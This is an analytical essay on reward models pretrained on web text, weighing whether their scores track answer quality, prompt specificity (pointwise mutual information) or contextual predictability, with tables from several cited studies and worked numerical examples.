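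It is unclear from the paper whether each gain is measured from that model's own starting score or from a common one. If the baseline is common, the web-text stage adds about 4 points to the final score. If each model has its own baseline, the web-text model also started higher, and its advantage could be nearly 12 points. All three averages match an average over five subsets rather than the benchmark's six, so one subset is probably missing. Ties, which has its own scoring rule, is a likely candidate.

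Almost all of the advantage over the base model comes from safety, where the difference is 16.3 points. On mathematics the difference is 1.7 points, or about three prompts. If training on mathematics pages had taught the model to recognise good mathematics, the benefit should have appeared there first. Perhaps the preference data taught the same mathematical skills, which would hide the earlier stage's contribution. Fan and colleagues suggest that the gain on the other subsets is small because the model forgot some of what it had learned when the data changed.

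A good starting point for a reward model also doesn't have to measure quality. Next-token prediction prepares a network very well for reward modelling, but few people would use a text's probability to measure its quality. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) pre-trains reward models on another task, quantifying the difference between two policies. In each case, pre-training may just teach the network to compare responses, and the preference data then teaches it which differences matter.

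### Training a policy with the score

Fan and colleagues next used their 7-billion-parameter reward model to train two Llama policies on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each problem, the policy writes eight answers and the reward model scores them. Training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely, with a KL penalty (λ = 0.1).

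They also ran a control using the same Qwen network with an untrained scoring layer. The layer's weights are arbitrary, so its score has no intended meaning. Reward models commonly start with such a layer. OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), for example, starts from a random linear function of the language model's final internal state. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved.

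| Source of reward | 3B policy, MATH | 3B policy, GSM8K | 8B policy, MATH | 8B policy, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 26.8 | 78.9 | 42.3 | 87.6 |
| Untrained head | 39.9 | 81.2 | 42.8 | 87.9 |
| Web-text reward model | 42.0 | 82.3 | 43.7 | 88.6 |
| Skywork, 3B | 43.9 | 81.9 | 46.5 | 88.4 |
| Skywork, 8B | 41.9 | 83.3 | 44.7 | 88.2 |

The web-text reward model's gains on math benchmarks are weaker evidence that the score tracks quality than they first appear, because the untrained head produces part of them. The trained model raises the smaller policy's accuracy on MATH by 15.2 points, roughly matching a Skywork model trained on millions of preference pairs. The untrained head raises it by 13.1 points, so about 86% of the gain needs no contrastive training. That share is about 68% for the same policy on GSM8K, and for the larger policy it is 36% on MATH and 30% on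 GSM8K.

The shares are lower for the 8B policy because its total improvement was much smaller, not because contrastive training did more for it. That training added 2.1, 1.1, 0.9 and 0.7 points across the four columns, with the smallest gains for the 8B policy. The 8B shares are also unreliable, since the untrained head's gains there are only 0.5 and 0.3 points. Fan and colleagues report each policy's best result over five epochs (passes through the training data), which favours every trained policy over the untrained starting point.

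Fan and colleagues conclude from this control that the improvements come from the learned reward signal and not from the initialisation. The table supports the narrower claim that contrastive training probably adds something, since the trained reward model beats the untrained one in all four columns. But the gains are small, and the comparison appears to use a single random head. The 0.7-point difference on GSM8K is about nine of its 1,319 test problems, and another random head might have scored that much higher or lower.

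The control also weakens the comparison with Skywork. Untrained heads rank responses at about chance on RewardBench 2, yet one of them produces most of the smaller policy's improvement on MATH. Accuracy after GRPO is therefore a poor measure of how well a reward model recognises good answers, at least in this set-up. Malik and colleagues found a similar result with another training algorithm, PPO, where reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on their benchmark produced policies of about the same ability.

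Another of their findings may favour the web-text model, however. Their policy was a Tulu model, descended from a Llama base model, and it improved less when the reward model was built on Llama Instruct, a different descendant of that base. They didn't test reward models from another family in this experiment, but Fan and colleagues' Qwen reward model is even less closely related to the Llama policies it trained. Both Skywork models are built on Llama, so the web-text model may have been at a disadvantage.

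### How a policy can improve without a useful reward

Shao and colleagues showed in 2025 that models such as Qwen2.5-Math can gain substantial accuracy when trained with random or incorrect rewards, as *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) recounts. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) studies three such rewards. The first is random, with 1 or 0 chosen by coin toss. The second is inverted, giving 1 to wrong solutions and 0 to right ones. The third rewards solutions that match a wrong answer common among the model's own attempts.

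The explanations differ. *Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes the result to contaminated data. The model had already seen the test problems, and reinforcement learning helped it recall them. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* also points to memorisation and traces it to particular layers of the network. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) instead examines clipping, a rule in GRPO and similar algorithms that limits how far one update can move the policy. With random rewards, clipped updates mainly change the policy's entropy, or how widely its answers vary. If a policy's most likely answer is right more often than a randomly sampled one, making its answers less varied could raise its accuracy without teaching it any mathematics.

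These results are a warning, but they may not explain Fan and colleagues' control. The best-known cases involve Qwen2.5-Math, while the policies here are Llama models, so an explanation based on what Qwen memorised doesn't apply to them. An untrained head, unlike a coin toss, also gives the same answer the same score every time, so a policy can learn to raise that score. GRPO usually divides by the spread of scores within each group, so even tiny differences between answers can affect training as much as large ones.

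The policy may have learned the expected form of an answer. Answers in these experiments were limited to 512 tokens, and a program had to find the final result to mark it. An answer that runs past the limit or states its result in an unexpected way gets no credit, even if its mathematics is sound. A network's final internal state probably reflects whether an answer is complete and how it is laid out, so a random head could easily reward these features.

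This would fit the large gain for the smaller policy on MATH, where solutions are long and initial accuracy was low. It fits the 8B policy less well, because that policy faced the same limit on MATH and hardly improved. A random head is also as likely to penalize complete answers as to reward them. Either this one happened to reward them, or the gain came from something that doesn't depend on the head's direction, such as a fall in entropy. Testing a few more random heads and counting unfinished and unreadable answers would do much to settle the question.

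### Choosing among answers from a fixed policy

Best-of-N selection avoids most of these problems because the policy doesn't change. Choosing at random among N answers is on average as accurate as generating one, so any reliable improvement must come from the ranking. Fan and colleagues tested two of their reward models, built on the 3-billion-parameter Llama and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, with three Llama policies and up to 32 answers per prompt. They used GSM8K and MATH500, which are sets of math problems; ToxiGen, where the task is to judge whether a statement is hateful; and IFEval, which tests whether a response follows precise instructions.

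The Llama-based reward model gave little or no improvement with the smallest policy and clearer gains with larger ones. The Qwen-based model gave bigger and steadier gains. Skywork's models were better in most settings, but the Qwen-based model matched or beat at least one of them in several cases on MATH500 and ToxiGen.

The centred model's 5.2-point gain with the 8B policy on GSM8K is probably the best evidence in the paper that the score contains something related to quality. The gain uses the highest accuracy at any N, including N = 1, so it can't be negative, and chance alone would make it slightly positive. But 5.2 points is about 69 test problems, far more than chance would produce. The reward model can therefore rank answers to the same question, which it couldn't do just by recognising the topic.

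Fan and colleagues also find it encouraging that the gap to Skywork narrows as the policy gets stronger. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because when most of a policy's answers are right, good and bad selectors often choose equally correct answers. Malik and colleagues used a weaker policy for their own best-of-N tests because stronger ones left too little variation to test a reward model's ability.

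The ToxiGen result should be interpreted differently because the policy answers only "Yes" or "No". When both words are among the candidates, the reward model just picks the one that fits better after the statement and question. This shows some understanding of hateful language, which the backbone may well have had from the start, but it doesn't require a concept of response quality beyond fit.

On the mathematics tasks, a score that measures coherence could favour answers that are finished, contain no abrupt jumps and reach a conclusion that follows from their steps. Such answers are more often correct. A score that measures predictability could favour the policy's most common answer, which is usually right when the policy solves over 80% of GSM8K. Choosing the most common answer can work well. On two sets of questions about images, Li and colleagues found that a majority vote among the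 candidates beat their trained scorer by 1.4 to 3.8 points. The same comparison on GSM8K, restricted to problems where the policy's most common answer is wrong, would be a much harder test of whether a web-text reward model gives higher scores to correct mathematics.

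## The case that the score tracks specificity to the prompt

A web-text reward model may be unable to tell correct mathematics from incorrect mathematics, because its ideal score is a density ratio and correctness can cancel out of that ratio completely. In an appendix, Li and colleagues show how this can happen in a deliberately simple model of text. If real text resembles that model, the score measures how well a response's subject fits the prompt and carries no information about whether the response is right.

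### How correctness cancels out

Li and colleagues describe a response by its topic t and by whether it is a correct or an incorrect version. They assume that the topic depends on the prompt but that the share of correct versions, η, is the same everywhere. The probability of a correct response on topic t is then p(t|x)η after prompt x and p(t)η overall, so η divides out:

$$\log\frac{p(t\mid x)\,\eta}{p(t)\,\eta}=\log\frac{p(t\mid x)}{p(t)}.$$

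An incorrect response has 1 − η in place of η, which divides out in the same way.

For example, suppose 80% of versions are correct whatever the prompt. Continuations about the height of a room make up 1% of all continuations but half of those that follow the room problem. Continuations about fractions also make up 1% of the total, but only 0.2% of those that follow the room problem.

| Continuation | Probability after the room problem | Overall probability | Ratio | Score (nats) |
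|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room, correct | 0.40 | 0.008 | 50 | +3.9 |
| Room, wrong | 0.10 | 0.002 | 50 | +3.9 |
| Fractions, correct | 0.0016 | 0.008 | 0.2 | −1.6 |
| Fractions, wrong | 0.0004 | 0.002 | 0.2 | −1.6 |

After this prompt, the correct answer about the room is four times as common as the wrong one, but it is also four times as common among the negatives, so the two get the same score. The correct answer is the positive and the wrong answer the negative in 0.40 × 0.002 = 0.08% of all comparisons for this prompt, and the roles are reversed in 0.10 × 0.008 = 0.08%. Training therefore doesn't favor either answer over the other. But it does train the model to score the wrong answer about the room 5.5 nats above a correct passage about fractions.

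Scoring responses higher for other properties of the response alone, such as clear writing or politeness, does not lower the loss by itself either, because these properties are as common among in-batch negatives as among positives. Suppose a scorer ignores the prefix and gives well-written text 2 points more than badly written text. The comparison adds 0.13 to the loss when the well-written text is the positive and 2.13 when the badly written text is. The average is 1.13, which is worse than the 0.69 (log 2) from giving both texts the same score. Each pair of texts in a batch is compared twice, with each text as the positive once, so a scorer that ignores the prefix can never get an average loss below log 2, however accurately it scores writing quality.

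The density ratio in the ideal score, p(y|x)/p(y), averages exactly 1 over randomly drawn prefixes, because p(y) is the average of p(y|x) over all prefixes. This holds for any response, whether it is an elegant proof or a page of nonsense. A response can therefore have a ratio above 1 after some prefixes only if it has a ratio below 1 after others.

The algebra is sound, so the argument depends on whether the share of correct versions is the same in every context. Li and colleagues call their example stylised and use it mainly to explain why they train on edited captions, where correctness does not cancel out.

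### When some writers are more reliable than others

Web pages vary in reliability. A textbook chapter is probably right more often than a hurried forum post, and a reader can usually tell them apart from the first few paragraphs. Suppose a corpus contains equal numbers of careful and careless documents. Careful documents continue correctly 90% of the time and careless ones 40%, so 65% of all continuations are correct. If the prefix reveals the kind of document, correctness adds the following amounts to the score, in addition to what the topic contributes.

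| | After a careful prefix | After a careless prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Correct continuation | log(0.90/0.65) = +0.33 | log(0.40/0.65) = −0.49 |
| Incorrect continuation | log(0.10/0.35) = −1.25 | log(0.60/0.35) = +0.54 |

The correct continuation scores about 1.6 nats higher than the incorrect one after a careful prefix, and about 1.0 nats lower after a careless one. Correctness now affects the score, but only through how well the continuation's quality matches the prefix's. These figures are derived from invented percentages, not measured on a trained reward model, and the derivation goes a step further than Li and colleagues' appendix.

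The general rule is short. If a is the share of correct continuations after this prefix and A is the share overall, the correct version leads the incorrect one by

$$\log\frac{a}{1-a}-\log\frac{A}{1-A}.$$

The correct continuation scores above the error only when the prefix suggests above-average reliability, so it can score lower even when the writer is usually right. Suppose the two kinds of document are 95% and 85% correct, which may better describe a filtered collection such as FineMath. After a prefix from the 85% kind, correct continuations are more than five times as common as errors, yet the error scores 0.46 nats higher. A score that measured predictability would rank the correct continuation above the error.

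Fan and colleagues gained 5.2 points on GSM8K by using the score to choose among answers to the same problem. There would be no gain if correctness cancelled completely, but matching an answer's quality to the prompt's could explain it. A tidy school word problem looks like the start of a carefully written page, so a model that matched quality would tend to score correct answers higher. It should then do worse on problems that contain spelling mistakes or muddled reasoning.

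The signal is weak, though. In the corpus with 90% and 40% reliability, knowing the kind of document provides an average of about 0.15 nats of information about whether the continuation is correct. In the room example, topic alone added 3.9 nats to the score of a continuation on the right subject. A short training run may therefore teach a model a lot about topic but very little about reliability.

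### Do language models match the quality of the prompt?

The derivation assumes that prefixes reveal how reliable a document is and that a network can learn to use that information. Language models could provide evidence for this, because they learn to estimate p(y|x) from web text. If careless text tends to continue carelessly, a model trained to predict text should also continue careless text carelessly.

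The closest match to the two kinds of document comes from *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023), in which Joshi, Rando and colleagues suggest that reliable web sources share features such as a formal style, and that a language model uses the prompt to infer what sort of source is writing. To test this, they trained a small network from scratch on arithmetic equations, each labelled with the agent that produced it. Truthful agents used the correct meaning of an operator 80% to 100% of the time, and untruthful ones 0% to 20% of the time. When the truthful agents were truthful about every operator, the network gave true answers a higher probability after a more truthful agent's label. This pattern was much less stable when each agent was truthful about different operators. So a network can learn to infer reliability from a prefix through next-token training, at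 least on a corpus built to contain the pattern.

Their evidence from a real model is more modest. They gave Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model, questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. A linear classifier, using only the model's internal state as it processed each question, predicted whether the answer would be truthful with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 65%. That is better than guessing, but the classifier may partly be detecting which questions are hard.

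Putting 20 truthful question-and-answer pairs in the prompt also made Alpaca's answers to other questions considerably more truthful, although using 10 pairs did not. This is better evidence of quality matching, because the examples contained no facts that would help with the new questions. But it isn't conclusive either, because Joshi and colleagues note that "no" is often the right answer on TruthfulQA, so the examples could have taught the model to disagree more.

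Experiments that put errors in the prompt produce much larger effects, but they are harder to interpret. Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, gave code models the first lines of a correct program with one operator reversed, such as a plus sign changed to a minus. One 2-billion-parameter model passed the tests 54.9% of the time when it continued the original lines and 3.1% when it continued the altered ones. With no partial code, it passed 9.3% of the time. The model may have matched the quality of the code it was given, but it also had to build on that code, and a reversed operator can make it difficult or impossible to write a correct program.

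Reasoning models can discard a bad start, so they provide a fairer test. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 of them one or two wrong solutions to a problem and told them to check each solution before writing their own. Accuracy typically fell by 10% to 20%, though the drop varied widely between models. On hard problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, one wrong solution reduced GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 51.9% to 17.5%, but GPT-5's only from 88.8% to 88.1%.

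Cheng and colleagues also compared the structure of solutions to the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers to make 24. The models' new attempts resembled the wrong solution they had been shown, even when the prompt stated that it was wrong. This looks more like anchoring on a particular approach than a general drop in standards. Separating the two explanations would require wrong solutions to a different problem, as Joshi and colleagues' truthful examples were about different questions.

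*Pigeonholing* (2026) reports a similar effect when the errors come from earlier turns of a conversation. GPT-4.1's accuracy on a spatial-reasoning problem without the errors was almost uncorrelated with its accuracy after two errors (rank correlation 0.13), so it could fail even problems it had solved reliably. For Gemini 2.5 Pro the correlation was 0.73, so it mostly still did best on the same problems.

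In other experiments, models recovered from errors. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) inserted mistakes into the models' reasoning. Success rates fell by an average of 78.1% for models with fewer than 30 billion parameters and 41.7% for larger ones, excluding the reasoning model R1, but every model corrected itself some of the time. In a similar test, *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) found that only 27.8% of continuations carried the mistake through to a wrong answer. Another 26.9% corrected it openly, and 45.3% reached the right answer without mentioning it.

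But modern assistants are a poor guide to how raw text continues, because their developers have trained them to get answers right. The Llama base models that Fan and colleagues turned into reward models had no such training. All four of their backbones are also no larger than the smallest models in the self-correction test, where inserted errors hurt the smaller models' performance most.

Learning which numbers follow is also less like checking a calculation when the prefix contains an error. Suppose the writer of the room problem squares 48 and gets 2,204 instead of 2,304. A continuation that uses 2,204 ends with a height of about 18.9 feet. One that uses the correct square ends with 16 feet, which is right but no longer follows from the text. If most writers carry on from their own figures, the ideal score is higher for the continuation that ends with 18.9 feet.

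### Training on captions of other images

Li and colleagues tested unrelated negatives directly in an early series of runs on images and captions. They fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model to match captions to images, using only captions of other images as negatives. It reached 99% accuracy on this task. On Multimodal RewardBench, where the task is to choose the better of two responses to a prompt about an image, it was correct 55.9% of the time. The same network with no reward training was correct 56.3% of the time when it ranked responses by the probability it gave them.

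Learning to match captions to images almost perfectly therefore did not make the model better at choosing the better response. The cancellation argument predicts this result, but Li and colleagues instead think that training on other images' captions amplified a shortcut based on length and style. On the safety and bias pairs, where response length strongly affects the result, the model scored 22.4%, far below chance, while a model trained on altered captions of the same image scored 45.1%.

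The shortcut may account for the whole difference between the two models. The safety and bias pairs make up about 11% of the benchmark, judging by how the published category scores combine. A gap of 22.7 points on those pairs adds about 2.4 points to the overall gap, and the model trained on altered captions led by only 2.3 points (58.2% to 55.9%). On everything else the two models would be about level, at roughly 60%. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that unrelated captions teach a model less about quality than altered ones do, but better evidence that success at the matching task doesn't carry over to judging responses.

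Li and colleagues also trained a scorer on images, using an image generated from a different prompt as the negative. It picked the correct image in 93% to 100% of such pairs. On the text-to-image part of a second benchmark, Multimodal RewardBench 2, its choices matched the reference judgements 52.7% of the time, slightly below the 53.2% that would come from always choosing the more common label. Images have no word count, so response length can't explain this failure. Training on pairs of images that differed in one planted detail raised the figure to 56.0%, but with 1,000 test pairs and a standard error of about 1.6 points, that gain could be partly due to chance.

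The nearest comparison for text is Fan and colleagues' experiment on where to split passages. When they allowed breaks only between sentences, their procedure discarded many passages and filled the batches with text from unrelated sources. The average gain on RewardBench 2 was 0.8 points, compared with 7.7 when breaks could fall anywhere. On mathematics it was 4.6 points instead of 16.1. They attribute the difference to negatives from the same web page, which are harder to reject. Where the break falls might also matter, because a model that sees half a sentence can learn which opening words complete it. Either way, text with unrelated negatives produced almost as little improvement as the image experiments did.

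Using negatives from the same page also changes what the ideal score measures. The positive and the negative usually have the same writer, so their topics are similar and the document's reliability cancels out. The ideal score then measures how well a continuation follows from the exact point where the prefix stops. This is still specificity, but to a line of reasoning instead of a subject, and it is probably the part of the signal closest to checking the mathematics.

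### An older case of learning topic instead of order

A similar problem arose with Google's BERT, a language model from 2018, years before anyone trained reward models on web text. Part of BERT's training was next-sentence prediction, the task of deciding whether the second of two passages followed the first or came from another document. Later studies found that this task did little for BERT's performance, and some developers dropped it.

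In *ALBERT*, Lan, Chen and colleagues (2019) suspected that the task was too easy. A passage from another document usually has a different topic, so the model could succeed without learning how one passage leads to the next. They replaced the task with sentence-order prediction, in which the model receives two consecutive passages from one document and predicts whether they are in their original order. The table compares three versions of the same small model.

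| Extra training task | Accuracy on next-sentence prediction | Accuracy on sentence order | Average on other language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4 | 53.3 | 79.0 |
| Next-sentence prediction | 90.5 | 52.0 | 79.2 |
| Sentence order | 78.9 | 86.5 | 80.1 |

The model trained on next-sentence prediction did no better than chance at predicting sentence order. Training on order also taught the model much of what it needed for next-sentence prediction, and it helped a little more on other tasks than next-sentence training did.

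The failure on order is surprising because the ideal score for next-sentence prediction depends on order. With equal numbers of true and random pairs, that score is again the PMI, log p(x, y) − log p(x) − log p(y). Swapping the passages leaves the last two terms unchanged but lowers the first if writers rarely use the swapped order. A perfect model would therefore have recognised most swapped pairs. The real model probably learned topic, which left little training pressure to learn anything finer once it reached 90.5% accuracy on its training task. A reward model trained on unrelated text could also learn only topic, and would then measure something cruder than specificity.

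The reward models trained on web text are less likely to fail this completely. Fan and colleagues started from networks that already predicted text well, and they often used negatives from the same page, whereas Lan and colleagues' model had 12 million parameters and was learning language from scratch.

### Is specificity part of quality?

Someone who believes the score tracks quality could accept much of this and reply that specificity is part of quality. Stock answers such as "Thank you for your question" have a PMI of zero and are also bad answers. If a policy tends to give vague or evasive answers, a score that measures specificity would help filter them out and would often match human judgments.

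Specificity is a good defence of the score when the choice is between a vague answer and a specific one, but it fails when the right answer is a common one. Suppose the correct response to a question is "No," which follows this question 20% of the time and questions in general 10% of the time. The ratio is 2, for a score of 0.7 nats. Suppose also that a popular myth follows this question 10% of the time but follows other questions only once in 10,000. The myth's ratio is 1,000, for a score of 6.9 nats. The myth is less probable than the correct answer but scores far higher, because people hardly ever repeat it in reply to anything else. Many TruthfulQA questions have this form, with a false premise that the right answer rejects.

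The reply also doesn't help much with best-of-N selection on mathematics, where few candidates are vague. Rewarding specificity might rule out an evasive or off-topic answer, but it gives no reason to expect the correct answer to score highest among the rest.

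## The case that the score tracks contextual predictability

Fan and colleagues describe what their models learn in terms closer to predictability than to quality or specificity. They argue that rejecting the in-batch negatives promotes "sensitivity to coherence and entailment at the prefix–continuation boundary". On this reading, a high score means that the text is what a reader would expect next, which log p(y|x) measures directly. The reading is also plausible because each backbone was a language model that already estimated log p(y|x) well, and the short training run changed it only slightly.

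The ideal score for unrelated negatives is the PMI, so the claim that the score tracks predictability can't be exactly right. But predictability and specificity often give the same ranking, and a developer who only wants the best of several answers may not care which one the model uses.

### When the two rankings agree

For two responses a and b to the same prompt, the identity PMI = log p(y|x) − log p(y) gives

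$$\text{PMI}(x,a)-\text{PMI}(x,b)=\big[\log p(a\mid x)-\log p(b\mid x)\big]-\big[\log p(a)-\log p(b)\big].$$

The last bracket compares the two responses' base rates, meaning how common each is after prompts in general. If the base rates are equal, the bracket is zero and the rankings agree. The rankings disagree when the response that is more predictable after this prompt is more common overall by an even larger factor. The table gives invented examples, in nats.

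| Response a | Response b | Lead of a in log p(y\|x) | Lead of a in log p(y) | Lead of a in PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "16 feet" | "8 feet" | +1.4 | 0 | +1.4 |
| A famous mathematician's name | An obscure one's name | +1.1 | +4.6 | −3.5 |
| "I don't know" | A specific answer | +1.6 | +10.8 | −9.2 |
| A 100-token answer | A 300-token answer | +200 | +204 | −4 |

In the row on names, PMI corrects a mistake if the famous name is only a lazy guess, but introduces one if that name is the right answer. In the last row, each token has a surprisal of 1 nat after the prompt and 1.02 nats without it, so total log-probability penalises length heavily, while PMI slightly rewards it.

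When one policy writes several solutions to the same mathematics problem, ranking them by log p(y|x) and by PMI probably gives the same order for bare answers. The orders can differ for worked solutions, even though these share a subject, a style and roughly a length. Bare answers such as 16 and 8 appear all over the web, and hardly any of those occurrences concern the height of the room in the earlier example. Worked solutions occur almost only after this problem, so a difference in how likely they are here largely cancels out of the PMI, as correctness did in the room example, but remains in log p(y|x). If most writers get the sum right, predictability explains Fan and colleagues' 5.2-point gain on GSM8K more easily than the ideal PMI does.

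However, training does push the model away from raw predictability. Suppose a batch contains a page of links with a loss of 1 nat per token and a derivation with a loss of 2, both 1,024 tokens long, and that each text's own prefix lowers its loss by 0.02 nats per token compared with the other prefix. The links have a log-probability of about −1,024 after their own prefix and −1,044 after the derivation's, while the derivation's log-probability is at most −2,048. A scorer that used log p(y|x) would pick the links after both prefixes and be right half the time, the same as chance.

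To do better, the model has to discount texts that are easy to predict anywhere. A rough discount is enough for most batches, because links and derivations differ so much in how easy they are to predict. That discount would be nearly the same for two solutions to the same problem, so finer differences in log p(y|x) would decide which one scores higher. Negatives from the same page probably need even less of a discount, since they tend to be about equally hard to predict. A model trained towards PMI could therefore end up selecting answers by predictability. This is a guess about what a model learns in a short training run, but it fits the evidence from best-of-N selection better than either extreme.

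### Checking whether base rates drive a ranking

In *PromptNCE*, Woodrow and Piech (2026) measure how much p(y) matters by dividing the variance of log p(y) by the variance of log p(y|x). A ratio R above 1 means that most of the variation in PMI comes from the base rates. They also rank pairs by the rarity of the response alone and compare that ranking with the true PMI ranking. Their three datasets contain enough human answers to estimate both probabilities by counting.

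| Dataset | Possible responses | R | Rank correlation of rarity with PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words: first word that comes to mind | 10,469 | 3.86 | 0.86 |
| GoEmotions: emotion in a Reddit comment | 28 | 2.69 | 0.77 |
| ChaosNLI: how one sentence bears on another | 3 | 0.07 | −0.03 |

On Words, a scorer given no cue would rank the pairs almost correctly. Woodrow and Piech asked Claude Sonnet 4 to estimate the probabilities. Its estimates of p(y|x) alone had a correlation of 0.22 with PMI on Words, and subtracting an estimated base rate raised this to 0.71. On ChaosNLI, the correlation was 0.78 with or without the subtraction.

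The same check would work on N answers to one prompt. A language model can supply log p(y|x), and its average probability for the answer after a sample of unrelated prompts can approximate p(y). If R is far below 1, ranking by PMI and ranking by predictability will pick nearly the same answers, so a developer can't tell from best-of-N results which one a reward model uses. If R is far above 1, ranking by PMI mostly favors rare answers. If R is near 1, a developer should also check the correlation between the two terms, because they may rise and fall together, as they would for worked solutions to one problem, and then the PMI hardly varies.

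### A judge that needs no training

If the score mostly measures predictability, a language model's own log-probabilities should work about as well as a trained reward model. Li and colleagues tested this with a log-likelihood judge, which ranks responses by the probability that a language model not trained for reward gives them. They used 500 hard questions that Claude wrote about photographs, and sampled 16 answers to each question from generators with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters. The larger generator's most common answer made up 85% of its samples on average, but was wrong on about a third of the questions. The table shows the percentage of questions for which each method chose a correct answer.

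| Selection method | 2B generator | 8B generator |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 67.2 | 64.8 |
| Majority vote | 73.6 | 66.8 |
| Log-likelihood judge, 2B | 71.4 | 76.0 |
| Trained head, 2B | 74.2 | 77.6 |
| Trained head, 8B | 76.2 | 74.0 |
| Any correct answer among the 16 | 94.0 | 88.4 |

With the 8B generator, the 2B trained head beat the majority vote by 10.8 points and the judge beat it by 9.2. The gap between the head and the judge is eight questions, and its confidence interval includes zero. So on the questions where an outside scorer helped most, Li and colleagues could detect little or no benefit from training the head. The judge probably succeeded partly because it was a different network from the generator. With the 2B generator, which is the same size as the judge and from the same family, the judge did no better than the vote.

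The trained heads clearly lead on reward benchmarks. The next table shows the percentage of pairs ranked correctly on Multimodal RewardBench and VL-RewardBench. VL-RewardBench is a set of 1,247 pairs that mostly test for hallucination, meaning claims the image doesn't support.

| Backbone | Multimodal RewardBench, head | Multimodal RewardBench, judge | VL-RewardBench, head | VL-RewardBench, judge |
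|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 70.8 | 56.3 | 66.9 | 56.9 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 72.4 | 57.1 | 68.0 | 52.5 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 69.2 | 56.5 | 60.2 | 57.0 |

Some of the 4B head's lead over the judge on Multimodal RewardBench comes from the safety and bias pairs, where length decides the result. Without those pairs and the simpler questions about images, the head still leads 63.3 to 50.7. On VL-RewardBench, its lead comes mainly from the hallucination pairs (77.4 to 52.2), as one would expect of a head trained to reject captions with an altered detail. The judge leads on general instructions, 46.4 to 42.0, though both score below chance.

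Results on the benchmarks and the hard questions may differ because of which models wrote the responses. The two responses in a benchmark pair often come from different models, whose typical length and phrasing change the log-probability without affecting the answer's quality. Answers sampled from one policy are mostly alike in length and phrasing, so the remaining differences in log-probability may depend more on content.

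It isn't clear how far this applies to web-text reward models, because Li and colleagues trained their heads on altered captions, not natural continuations. The head and the judge could also be equally accurate but make different choices, and their results do differ on tests with edited captions. Running a log-likelihood judge on Fan and colleagues' GSM8K candidates would take little compute and give a much more direct comparison.

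### The most probable text is not the best text

Even if the score tracks predictability, it could still be a reasonable stand-in for quality, because nonsense and many mistakes are improbable. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) asked 146 crowdworkers to rate the quality of 100 continuations with a wide range of log-probabilities under a language model. Ratings rose with log-probability up to about −58 and then fell, a pattern they call the likelihood trap.

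One prompt was the start of a news story about the Atlanta Falcons. A reasonable continuation had a log-probability of −74, while one that finished the sentence and then repeated the opening of the prompt had a higher log-probability of −14. Zhang and colleagues note that Holtzman and colleagues had found in 2019 that the most probable outputs in open-ended writing were extremely repetitive. In machine translation, too, searching harder for the most probable output makes translations worse after a point.

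The trap matters little for a single sample but more when selecting among many. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with GPT-2, an early language model, fewer than 0.5% of samples lay beyond the turning point. But the chance that 32 independent samples include at least one such sample is up to 15%, and a log-likelihood judge would then always pick one, because it picks the most probable candidate. Subtracting log p(y) wouldn't help with the Falcons example, since hardly any other prompt leads to those words.

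People rarely write like this, so the error is presumably in the model's estimate of p(y|x), not in natural text. Newer models may be less prone to it. But a reward model that inherits its backbone's estimates could also inherit this error, and random web continuations provide few examples that would correct it.

### Rewarding a model for predicting the true continuation

Several recent methods use predictability as a reward while avoiding part of this problem. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, let a model reason before predicting the next token of a text and reward it for a correct prediction. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) does the same with longer segments, comparing the predicted segment with the true one. *From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026) explains that these methods turn prediction into a pseudo-reward because raw text has no objective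 check on correctness.

A log-likelihood judge rewards a response for being probable, whereas these methods reward a model for anticipating what a person wrote, even if that text was improbable. A bland response therefore earns no reward unless the person's text was also bland. Computing this reward requires the true continuation, which isn't available when a reward model scores answers to a new prompt.

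Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, tested whether better prediction leads to better writing. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to plan the next chapter of a book, using 22 recent books for training and 4 for testing. A frozen copy of the model then computed the perplexity (the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token) of the real next chapter with and without the plan. A plan received the full reward if it cut perplexity by 2%, or about 0.02 nats per token. The frozen copy then wrote chapters from the plans, and people who work in creative writing compared them. The table gives the estimated probability, in percent, that a reader prefers the chapter written with a trained plan.

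| Criterion | Against no plan | Against an untrained model's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 76.5 | 64.7 |
| Creativity | 81.2 | 70.6 |
| Language | 80.0 | 58.8 |
| Plot | 52.9 | 62.5 |
| Characters | 46.7 | 61.5 |

The overall result supports the assumption that predicting good text better leads to better text. The support is fairly weak, because each column rests on about 20 comparisons, too few to distinguish 64.7% from an even split. Oddly, compared with having no plan, the trained plans improved creativity and language but not plot, which one would expect a plan to help first. Across 60 comparisons, the gain in prediction had a rank correlation of 0.33 with readers' choices, so it carries some information about quality but misses a lot. In early trials, readers almost always preferred the published chapter to a generated one, although a model usually assigns a higher probability to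 its own writing than to a novelist's.

Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2025), in *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks*, found that the reward drove the model towards generic advice, such as the remark that the chapter is interesting. They therefore subtracted from the reward a multiple of the gain that the same plan produced on a random chapter from another book. Advice that fits any chapter then earns little, which moves the reward from predictability towards specificity. The ratio of distinct words to total words in the plans rose from 0.046 to 0.136, and the plans became more specific to their chapters. Gurung and colleagues didn't report whether readers preferred the resulting stories.

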